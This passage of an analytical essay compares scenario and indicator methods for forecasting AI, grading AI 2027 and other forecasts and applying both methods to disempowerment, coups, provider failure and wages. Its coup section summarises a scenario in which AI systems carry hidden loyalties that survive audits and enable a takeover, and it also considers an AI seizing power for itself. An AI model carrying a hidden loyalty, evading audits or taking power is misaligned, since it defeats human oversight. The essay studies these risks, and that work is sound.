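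Forecasts should also be compared with each other. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. So *AI 2027* could be too fast by a quarter and still be closer to the truth than most forecasts from the same time.

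Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports more mixed results from a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents overestimated technical progress, expecting AI to score 88% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the real score was 81%. They also underestimated the commercial effects, expecting only about half the revenue that leading AI companies actually earned.

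### Errors in the timelines model

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code of the model that *AI 2027* used to predict when superhuman programmers would arrive. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, one of the problems titotal found was that the curve the forecasters had shown the public didn't match the one in their simulations.

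The forecasters disagreed with most of titotal's criticisms but accepted that the model had some outright errors. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved one version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. They defended publishing the model, arguing that the alternative was to rely on intuition alone and that others can only correct a model they can see.

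A shift of 27 months is large for a scenario whose main events take place within one year. But the model was only one input to the scenario. Lifland had suspected that the model contained unknown mistakes, and his personal median was 2030 when the model's was December 2028. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth.

The scenario's grade also depends on which curve is used. By February 2026, the length of programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical simulation where superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. It was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the forecasters had published by mistake.

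In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work. OpenAI and Google have released figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own researchers give it. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam calculates that the published *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high by this measure and finds that the gap is growing.

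Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the same area may work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a gap of more than tenfold. If task lengths double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, a hundredfold gap takes a little over two years to close and a tenfold gap about 13 months. Both periods would be longer if real tasks are lengthening more slowly, as Naam's evidence suggests. *AI 2027* predicted some difference between tests and real work, so the data are stronger evidence against a literal reading of the curve than against the forecast itself.

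### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The forecasters' expectations changed several times in one year. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and to November 2027 in August. FutureSearch, which had contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project, moved its median for a similar milestone only from 2032 to 2031.

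METR's study of Anthropic brought another change in November. METR had found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 according to The Indian Express, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The arithmetic is roughly

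1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

In *AI 2027*, that level of acceleration comes five months later. The scenario was therefore too fast on most measures in August, but too slow in November on acceleration, the measure that matters most to its plot.

The forecasters' own model also failed to anticipate the November estimate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. All six forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Naam mentions a competing explanation from economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration.

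### Predicting the technology and predicting the structure

A single multiplier does not separate predictions about what AI can do from predictions about who controls it. The table compares examples of both.

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
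| Leader's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models' lag, mid-2026 | about 6 months | 4 or 7 months |
| Chinese AI projects, mid-2026 | government combines them | no sign of this |

*AI 2027* was mostly right about the direction of technical and commercial change but wrong about its speed. Revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario. Unlike the errors about speed, the structural errors won't necessarily be corrected by time. If the leading companies stay level, the scenario will be wrong about the leader's advantage however fast AI improves.

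That advantage is important to the plot. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain can slow down because the American government gives it most of its domestic rivals' compute. If several companies were level, the government would have no obvious choice of recipient. A reader who accepts the scenario's account of the technology should therefore think more about what several companies could agree on than about what one company will choose.

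Even the corrected figure is hard to check. One commenter asked which company was supposed to be in front, since different developers lead in different areas. The August estimate of China's lag also exists in two versions. It is seven months in one and four in the other, with a note that four is probably too low because no Chinese model seemed to match Mythos. In both versions, the forecasters judged their prediction of six months "basically right".

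They also still consider 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, though they admit they don't know the real figure. Epoch AI's estimates imply a share of 7% to 13% once smuggled chips are included, so 12% is possible but towards the top of the range.

FutureSearch finds the political similarities between the scenario and real events unnerving. In the scenario, the Department of Defense starts contracting directly with the leading company in early 2026. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Later in the scenario, companies sideline employees who sympathise with AI safety, which FutureSearch compares with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused some military uses of its models. This comparison is loose, because the scenario has a government growing closer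 to a dominant company, whereas the real government punished one leading company and gave more work to its rival OpenAI. Whether the forecast succeeded therefore depends on whether it is judged on its broad themes, which match, or on who holds power over whom, which does not.

### Whether open models faded

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It argues that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that the United States should guard its leading companies' secrets. Two years later, a scorecard on its eight main predictions rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction rated wrong was that open-source models would fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting advantage.

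Aschenbrenner's wording was milder. He expected open-source projects to have a much harder time competing, because companies had stopped publishing their most important ideas. The scorecard uses the stronger reading on the grounds that the essay's policy advice depends on it. If a foreign government can download a nearly equal model a few months later, protecting the best model gains only those months.

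Even the milder version of the prediction looks wrong on capability so far. The scorecard put the best open-weight models three to six months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, and the British government estimated about three months. Closed models are still the most capable and receive most of the money. Investors who relied on the prediction may have done well, but governments that did so would have overestimated how long a technical lead lasts.

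Secrecy could still matter even though the prediction failed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security than companies have adopted, so the effect of such security is untested. But events do count against his expectation that ordinary commercial secrecy would be enough to leave open models behind.

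### One dominant model in 2023

In a structural analysis from September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market dominated by one model, GPT-4. They argued that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than several. GPT-4 was then six months old. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed its original version.

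The 2023 analysis gave a reasonable description at the time, but it was a poor guide to the following year. It was right that high training costs are a barrier to newcomers. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, so newcomers can soon afford to match last year's models even if they can't afford to match the newest one, and market shares alone can't show this.

The count of 16 developers can mislead in the other direction, by overstating how close the competition is at the frontier. In November 2024, matching a model from March 2023 was easier than matching the best current model, so the count measures how quickly AI spreads. Korinek and Vipra cited better evidence of close competition in 2024, from blind comparisons of leading models. They described intense competition between the leaders but still expected concentration to increase.

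That expectation is hard to grade because it has no date or threshold, and the result depends on the measure. The number of developers has grown several times over, yet three companies still receive most of what businesses spend on language models. On Menlo Ventures' figures, a 2023 forecast that the top three would have more than 80% of enterprise spending at the end of 2025 would have been right, but a forecast that OpenAI would have the largest share would have been wrong. The theory offered some support for both forecasts, so a structural argument needs a specific forecast before anyone can count it as a success.

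Forecasts that extrapolate from compute have a similar weakness. Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast, compared the compute available for AI with estimates of what a human-level system would need. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it was about right on spending but wrong on algorithmic progress. Such an error grows quickly. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years will expect a fivefold gain over six years. If efficiency instead triples every year, the gain is more than 700-fold.

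### Stress tests and credit booms

Finance has a much longer record, because there have been enough banking crises to test both methods. Its scenario method is the stress test, in which regulators describe a hypothetical recession, with a fall in output and house prices, and calculate whether banks would have enough capital to survive it. Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements found in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012) that the tests carried out before 2008 had failed to reveal the weaknesses that led to the crisis. In Iceland, stress tests in August 2008 suggested that the banks were resilient, but the three largest collapsed that October.

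Borio and his colleagues attribute this partly to the calm before a crisis. When losses are low and asset prices are high, models based on recent data underestimate how badly things can go, and severe scenarios seem far-fetched to the people who have to approve them. The models also often left out feedback, such as many banks selling the same assets at once. Borio and his colleagues concluded that stress tests are poor at giving early warning but can be useful once a crisis has begun. In 2009, for example, American regulators used one to work out how much capital 19 large banks needed, which helped restore confidence.

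The structural method looks for conditions that have tended to come before crises. Borio and Philip Lowe drew attention to rapid credit growth in 2002, and later work developed their approach into a standard indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap:

gap = (credit / GDP) − (long-run trend of credit / GDP).

International banking rules adopted in 2010 use the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and that ratio's long-term trend, as a guide to when banks should hold extra capital. They suggest that banks start building it up when the gap exceeds two percentage points, and that the requirement reach its maximum at ten. The gap doesn't identify what will trigger a crisis or when, but it can rise during the calm years in which stress tests look reassuring.

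Its main weakness is false alarms. Suppose an indicator gives a warning before 80% of crises and also in 20% of other years, and a crisis follows in 5% of all years. The chance that a warning is correct is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

so about five out of six warnings are false. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alarms but misses more crises. Some "false" alarms may also be successes, if regulators responded to them and prevented a crisis.

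Indicators can look better than they are when researchers test them against past crises. If researchers test 60 useless indicators, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work, about three will seem to work. Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel compared how badly the 2008 crisis affected different countries and found that most of the commonly cited causes could not explain the differences. This criticism applies less to the credit gap, because Borio and Lowe had singled out credit before the crisis. But the trend used to calculate the gap changes as new data arrive, so a gap that looks obvious now might not have been visible then. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself.

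Researchers can estimate the credit gap's error rates because they have dozens of crises to test it against. AI has had no comparable series of catastrophes, so nobody can calculate how often a high concentration of compute precedes one. An HHI of 1,800 is a threshold for examining mergers, and no such record supports using it as a warning of danger from AI.

### Few cases and interested graders

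Most of the graders have a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, FutureSearch contributed to the original forecast, and the supposedly independent tracker uses the project's grades as one of its reference points. The person who graded *Situational Awareness* runs a website for that purpose and relied heavily on Claude, one of the AI systems whose progress was being graded. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. A reader can't tell whether 48% is impressive without knowing how likely each prediction seemed beforehand.

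Self-grading has some value. The AI Futures Project publishes its predictions and calculations, so others can redo the averages, and it has reported results that embarrass it. An outsider with the same spreadsheet could still choose different categories, as the range from 58% to 84% shows.

The number of predictions also exaggerates the amount of evidence. If AI progress is slower than expected, many predictions from the same story fail together. When *n* predictions have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they contain about as much information as

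*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen for illustration, 15 predictions are worth about 2.9 and 53 are worth about 3.2. Grading more lines of *AI 2027* therefore adds very little, and grading a second scenario by different people would add much more. There is a selection problem too, since people mostly grade scenarios that became famous, and a scenario that seemed wrong from the beginning is less likely to become famous.

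A scenario's early successes also do little to support its later, more alarming parts if people with rival views predicted the same events. Suppose someone who expects AI to automate its own development by 2027 would have given the events of 2025 a 60% chance, and someone who expects bottlenecks to prevent this would have given them 50%. Observing those events multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by only 1.2 (60/50).

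The acceleration at Anthropic could be far more informative. The AI Futures Project's August model gave it less than a 4% chance, so if a model that predicted faster progress had given it 20%, the acceleration would multiply the odds in favour of that model by at least five. But this assumes that the estimate of 1.7 is correct. METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up had been only 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.24. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because, as Naam points out, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

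## Four questions put to both methods

There is no series of past AI catastrophes against which to test either method, but we can still ask what each would contribute to a particular question. The four questions here range from a slow loss of human influence, which has only partial precedents, to the loss of a supplier, which has many.

### Could people lose influence without a disaster?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system plotting against them. In this account, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, organisations that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't, and the incentive to look after people weakens. States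 that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxes, so they can be less responsive to their citizens, but they still need human soldiers and officials.

Labour's share of American GDP, which has stayed at around 60% for over a century, is one obvious indicator. Kulveit and colleagues propose others, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much these systems spend without supervision. They concede that analysts often have no external reference point for judging how well a society serves its people. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. If managers approve 98% of an AI system's recommendations, for example, the system may be excellent or the managers may have stopped checking.

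Familiar measures could improve as people lose influence. Suppose workers receive 60% of all income. If the economy grows tenfold while their income doubles, their share falls to 12%. Workers might also own stock in the companies that gain, though Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership may not preserve power. English landowners were rich when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost influence to entrepreneurs.

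Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk, in which an abrupt event destroys or permanently cripples civilisation, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh's example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media have destroyed public trust. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and riots and wars follow. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

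Only Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that happens without a disaster, which affects what to measure. In Kasirzadeh's account, the warning sign would be that power grids, markets and public services take longer to recover from small shocks, but in Kulveit's, services could recover faster every year while people lose all say in how they run. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track the build-up to a collapse by arguing that its complexity is a reason to develop better monitoring. But the paper leaves the critical thresholds to later work, so we still wouldn't know when a collapse was near.

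Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their position declining may organise against it, and the conflict could slow or reverse the trend. The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance but expect it to weaken as companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

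A toy model shows how much depends on this disagreement. Let *x* be human influence as a fraction of today's, *a* the yearly loss to automation and *b* the strength of resistance:

yearly change in *x* = −*a* + *bx*(1 − *x*).

Resistance grows with the influence people have lost, 1 − *x*, but it also depends on the influence they still have, *x*. If *b* is 0.1 and automation removes 2 percentage points a year, influence settles at about 72%. If automation removes 3 points a year, resistance never fully offsets the loss, and influence reaches zero after roughly a century. After five years, influence is at 92% in the first case and 88% in the second, and no existing measure could detect that difference. Scenarios can describe why resistance might weaken, but neither they nor current indicators establish how strong it is.

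### Could a small group or an AI system seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people, who can refuse orders. In its most elaborate scenario, the chief executive of a leading AI company replaces the research staff with obedient AI systems. With no employees left to notice, the executive orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person. Each generation passes this loyalty to its successor. The systems pass their security tests and the armed forces eventually deploy them, after which a single order is enough to carry out the coup.

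There are shorter routes. A head of state could get military AI that openly obeys one person, or a group with far better hacking tools could take over other people's weapons. The plotters wouldn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop others from intervening.

Analysts could measure something at each step of the longer chain:

| Step | Possible indicator | What it could miss |
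|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | Share of research that AI carries out | Who gives the AI its instructions |
| A few people control the best systems | Number of leading developers and the gaps between them | Limits on access inside each company |
| Hidden loyalties survive testing | Results of independent audits | Loyalties that auditors can't detect |
| Armed forces deploy autonomous weapons | Number of weapons and suppliers | Whose orders the weapons follow in a constitutional crisis |

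The first step has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, though AI can't yet design its own successor without people. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures use different baselines, but the gap suggests that research has sped up less than code output.

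Market shares measure only part of the second step. Five developers with equal market shares have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000 whether thousands of employees can use the strongest models or only five executives can. Forethought expects access within companies to narrow as models become more dangerous and as AI replaces researchers. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call a case extreme if AI helps a few actors acquire power, they use that power to disempower most people, and their position becomes entrenched. Figures on chips and customers are mainly evidence about the first condition.

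Forethought's scenario gives reason to doubt the reliability of audits, though they seem to offer more direct evidence. Suppose 5% of systems have a hidden loyalty, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 90% of hidden loyalties, a system that passes has about a 0.5% chance of having one. If the developer's AI is so far ahead of the auditors' AI that the audit catches only 10%, the chance is still about 4.5%.

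We can't infer how likely this is from past coups. Mature democracies have rarely had military coups, but that record depends on soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions, and AI could make soldiers unnecessary. The capabilities Forethought describes were also far beyond what AI systems could do in April 2025, when the report came out.

The scenario is more useful for judging policies. In the race models, fewer developers usually means less pressure to skip precautions. But in Forethought's fictional example, the American government merges frontier development into one project in 2030, and the project's director uses its AI to take over the country. Forethought therefore advises against a single project unless one is needed to reduce other risks.

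An AI system could also seize power for itself, and that risk is connected to the risk of a human coup. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it, which would make it easier for a system with its own aims to take over.

### What happens if a major provider fails?

Organisations can lose access to an AI model that still works well. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of a dispute over military uses, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. Military users could not have foreseen from records of technical reliability that they might lose Claude.

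Market shares give a rough idea of how well other providers could cope with the loss of one. If a provider with a share *s* of demand disappears, the others must expand by a proportion *s* / (1 − *s*) to serve everyone. If they all have spare capacity *r*, they can replace a provider whose share is no more than

*r* / (1 + *r*).

With 30% spare capacity (an invented figure), that limit is 23%. By Menlo Ventures' estimates of enterprise spending, the other providers could replace Google (21% of spending) but not OpenAI (27%) or Anthropic (40%). Spending is an imperfect measure of the computing power customers need. The formula also assumes customers can switch immediately, but even firms that use several models mostly rely on one.

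Failures can also start further up the supply chain. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI compute. The last figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which give these three companies at most about 60%. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, existing models would keep running, but a failure at a cloud company could stop them immediately. A hospital that pays two model developers so that it has a backup may find that both rent from the same cloud company. Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes.

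A scenario can trace what happens after the provider fails. Its customers all turn to the second-largest provider and overload it, then overload the third. Some try to do the work by hand, but the people who knew how have left. One reason, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Market shares would not show the overloads or the loss of skills.

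Short interruptions to online services happen often enough to be counted, so past frequencies are more useful for them than for coups. There is no such record for a long failure of several AI providers at once. Neither method can establish the total harm without better disclosure of who depends on which models.

### Who receives the economic gains?

Prices, profits and wages each show part of how the gains from AI are divided. The steep fall in language-model prices benefits customers, though some of that benefit may depend on investors covering the developers' losses. Labour's share of income measures how much goes to workers as a group, but not how much AI has changed that share.

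Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a model to explore what would happen to wages if AI could eventually do every task that people can, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They divide all work into small tasks, a share Φ of which machines can do. People must do the rest. With Korinek and Suh's value for how easily one task can substitute for another, output while labour is still scarce is

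*Y* = *A* / (Φ² / *K* + (1 − Φ)² / *L*),

where *A* is productivity, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Labour's share of income is the second term in the brackets divided by the sum of both.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can initially do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. If machines could do 70% of tasks and there were no new capital, wages would fall by 17% and labour's share of income would drop to 46%. If the capital stock doubled at the same time, wages would rise by 56% and labour's share would be 63%, because there would be much more equipment and people would still be essential for the remaining tasks. Wages therefore depend on how quickly investment grows relative to automation. If machines could do 82% of tasks with no new capital, an extra unit of labour would be worth no more than an extra unit of capital, and wages would be 64% below their starting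 level.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, never complete | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fast at first, but some tasks remain out of reach | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

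Wages rise at first in both the business-as-usual and baseline AGI scenarios, so a few good years for workers wouldn't show which of these futures we were in. The scenarios differ in whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, which machines would eventually reach. Korinek and Suh's tasks are much smaller than those in occupational statistics, so existing data can't show how many remain or how hard they are.

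Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the baseline AGI scenario. In the business-as-usual scenario, workers keep their share of income, at least initially. Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument therefore partly depends on the same unanswered question about tasks.

Korinek and Suh's main model also leaves out much of how income and wealth are distributed. A single representative household owns all the labour and capital, so it can grow richer even as its wages collapse. In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and many live mainly on wages, so the same collapse could ruin some while enriching others. In another version of the model, production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as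 minerals. Wages then eventually collapse however complex the remaining tasks are, and whoever owns that resource receives part of the gains.

### Known mechanisms and untried ones

Indicators work best when the link between the number and the outcome is known and stable. An accurate indicator can still mislead if that link changes in a way its designers did not account for. Labour's share of income was a reasonable guide to workers' importance while every new machine still needed people. If AI removes that need, the share may fall only after workers have lost much of their bargaining power. Similarly, passing a security audit is good evidence only while auditors can detect what developers might hide.

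Scenarios can describe such changes before they happen, but they can't supply frequencies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. They find neither for AI risk, and note that forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. For the worst outcomes, a record of similar events may never exist. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) observe that humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens.

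This argument is strongest for coups and gradual disempowerment, and weaker for provider failures, which have more precedents. Korinek and Suh have a precise model, but they can't use it to determine which of their assumptions about human tasks is true.

People can also change an outcome by acting on what they believe about it. Jedlička's example is a sound bank that fails because its customers withdraw their money after hearing that it will fail. A story about AI-enabled coups could instead help prevent them by leading governments to adopt safeguards. If no coup followed, that wouldn't show that the story had been wrong.

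### What the advocates can answer

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure the present better than write dated scenarios. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when organisations use it, not when developers train it. Before a better model changes society, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to adapt, so there are many opportunities to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they don't describe 2035 in detail because human and political choices could lead to radically different futures. Yet their original essay describes an undated scenario in which AI is far more advanced and people spend more of their time specifying and supervising its work.

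Their approach is most useful for analysing provider failure. They want many suppliers and strong defences outside the models, and they warn that limiting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. As a precedent, they cite the computer worms that spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. They also take gradual harms such as inequality and democratic decline seriously, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Their approach is much less useful for analysing coups because they exclude military AI.

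On economic gains, Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* predict that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and that for workers "everything will change yet mostly stay the same". A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that this is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

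Tim O'Reilly, Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato look at incentives instead, arguing that the best way to anticipate AI's harms is to examine how the companies that control it make money. Their work on online platforms describes companies that served users well while growing, then used their control over search results to favour paid ones. This approach suits the question of economic gains, because analysts using it would watch for price rises and worse service once customers find it hard to leave. It also helps explain why companies would replace workers even if society as a whole lost influence. It is less helpful for assessing the risk of coups, since someone who wants to rule a country may not care about profit.

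Kokotajlo's case for concrete scenarios is strongest where the order of events matters. For example, each step in Forethought's chain suggests a different safeguard, such as auditing AI systems before they help build their successors. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors have pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to be equally specific about the future, and see the lack of detail as a weakness in the pair's position.

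Kokotajlo's record suggests a limit to what this achieves. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but report that those about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. This is only one forecast, but *AI 2027* also did better on the technology than on who would control it. Wages and human influence depend on how millions of people and institutions respond to AI, and more detail about the technology is little help in predicting those responses.

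## Using indicators and scenarios together

Indicators can help an analyst choose between scenarios only if someone has worked out what each scenario implies for the indicators. The simplest way to do this is to choose a measurement in advance and write down what each possible result would mean.

### Signposts and Bayes' rule

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that would favour one scenario over others. Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance to a scenario in which one company dominates frontier AI by 2030. As a signpost, the analyst chooses whether any developer's best model is more than six months ahead of every competitor's at the end of 2027. The analyst thinks such a lead has a 60% chance of appearing if the industry is heading for dominance, and a 20% chance otherwise. If *S* is the scenario and *E* is the lead, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the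 scenario once the lead has appeared:

P(*S* given *E*) = P(*S*) × P(*E* given *S*) / [P(*S*) × P(*E* given *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*E* given not *S*)]

= (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%.

The result depends only on the starting probability and the ratio of 60% to 20%, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. An observation with a 15% chance under the scenario and a 5% chance otherwise has the same ratio, so it would also raise the probability from 30% to 56%.

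The absence of a lead is evidence too. It has a 40% chance under the scenario and an 80% chance otherwise, so the scenario's probability would fall from 30% to (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 18%. An analyst who would raise the probability to 56% after seeing a lead but leave it at 30% without one is making a mistake. Before the end of 2027, the analyst gives a lead a 32% chance, and the average of 56% and 18%, weighted by the chance of each result, equals the starting probability of 30%. An analyst who knew beforehand that the evidence would strengthen a scenario should already have raised its probability.

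The likelihood ratio usually comes from judgement. Someone who thinks a lead is only 1.5 times as likely under the scenario would raise the scenario's probability from 30% to 39% after seeing one. People who agree on a signpost can therefore still disagree about the future, but their disagreement narrows to how much a lead in 2027 would reveal about 2030.

A second observation with a likelihood ratio of three would raise the probability from 56% to 79%, but only if the two observations are independent within each scenario. A developer with a much better model will probably also gain customers, so an analyst who counts both the lead and the customer growth at full strength counts some of the evidence twice.

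Many popular indicators fit every scenario about equally well, so their likelihood ratios are close to one. We would expect language model prices to fall if competition stays strong, but also if companies are selling at a loss until weaker rivals give up, as Korinek and Vipra fear. The prices survivors charge after a large competitor leaves would be a better signpost. Early wage growth has the same weakness as falling prices in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

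An indicator chosen after seeing the data is also much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a scenario's supporters search 20 indicators for a match, and each has a 10% chance of matching by coincidence if the scenario is false. The chance of at least one match is then 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A match is therefore at most 1/0.88, or 1.14, times as likely if the scenario is true, and finding one should raise a 30% probability that the scenario is true to no more than 33%. The same problem arises when a reader can match one event to several passages of a scenario, as with Claude Mythos Preview and *AI 2027*. To avoid this, an analyst can write down the data source, date, threshold and likelihoods before looking at the data.

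### Forecasting within each scenario

Signposts help to estimate which scenario is coming. Conditional forecasts address what would follow if it came, and a simple formula connects the two. If exactly one of the scenarios *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ₙ will happen, the overall forecast of a quantity *Y* is

E(*Y*) = P(*S*₁) × E(*Y* given *S*₁) + P(*S*₂) × E(*Y* given *S*₂) + … + P(*S*ₙ) × E(*Y* given *S*ₙ),

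where E means the expected, or average, value.

The largest application of this idea to AI is a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, which works on improving predictions, and several universities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three levels of AI capability in 2030:

- Under slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
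- Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robots do the dishes as fast as people.
- Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Progress could easily be fast in software and slow in robotics, and so might not fit any one scenario neatly. Participants therefore estimated which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match. Because the panel would choose only one, the three scenarios are mutually exclusive, unlike the British government's five.

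Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed the survey, which took about eight hours on average. The table shows the average probability the economists gave each scenario and their median forecast of annual US GDP growth over the five years to 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | GDP growth |
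|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The formula gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or 2.47%. When the economists forecast growth without assuming any scenario, their median was 2.5%. The match is reassuring but was not guaranteed, because the formula is exact for averages but not necessarily for medians.

Many individual forecasts failed a stricter test. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks growth would then have a 50% chance of exceeding 4%. Their overall chance of growth above 4% must be at least 15%, so they would contradict themselves if they also gave growth above 3.5% only a 10% chance. Karger and colleagues ran a similar check on how widely each person's forecasts were spread. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers were incoherent, even after participants had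 a chance to correct mistakes. Some of these failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers. Someone who makes only an overall forecast can't notice such a contradiction, because they have no scenario forecasts to compare it with.

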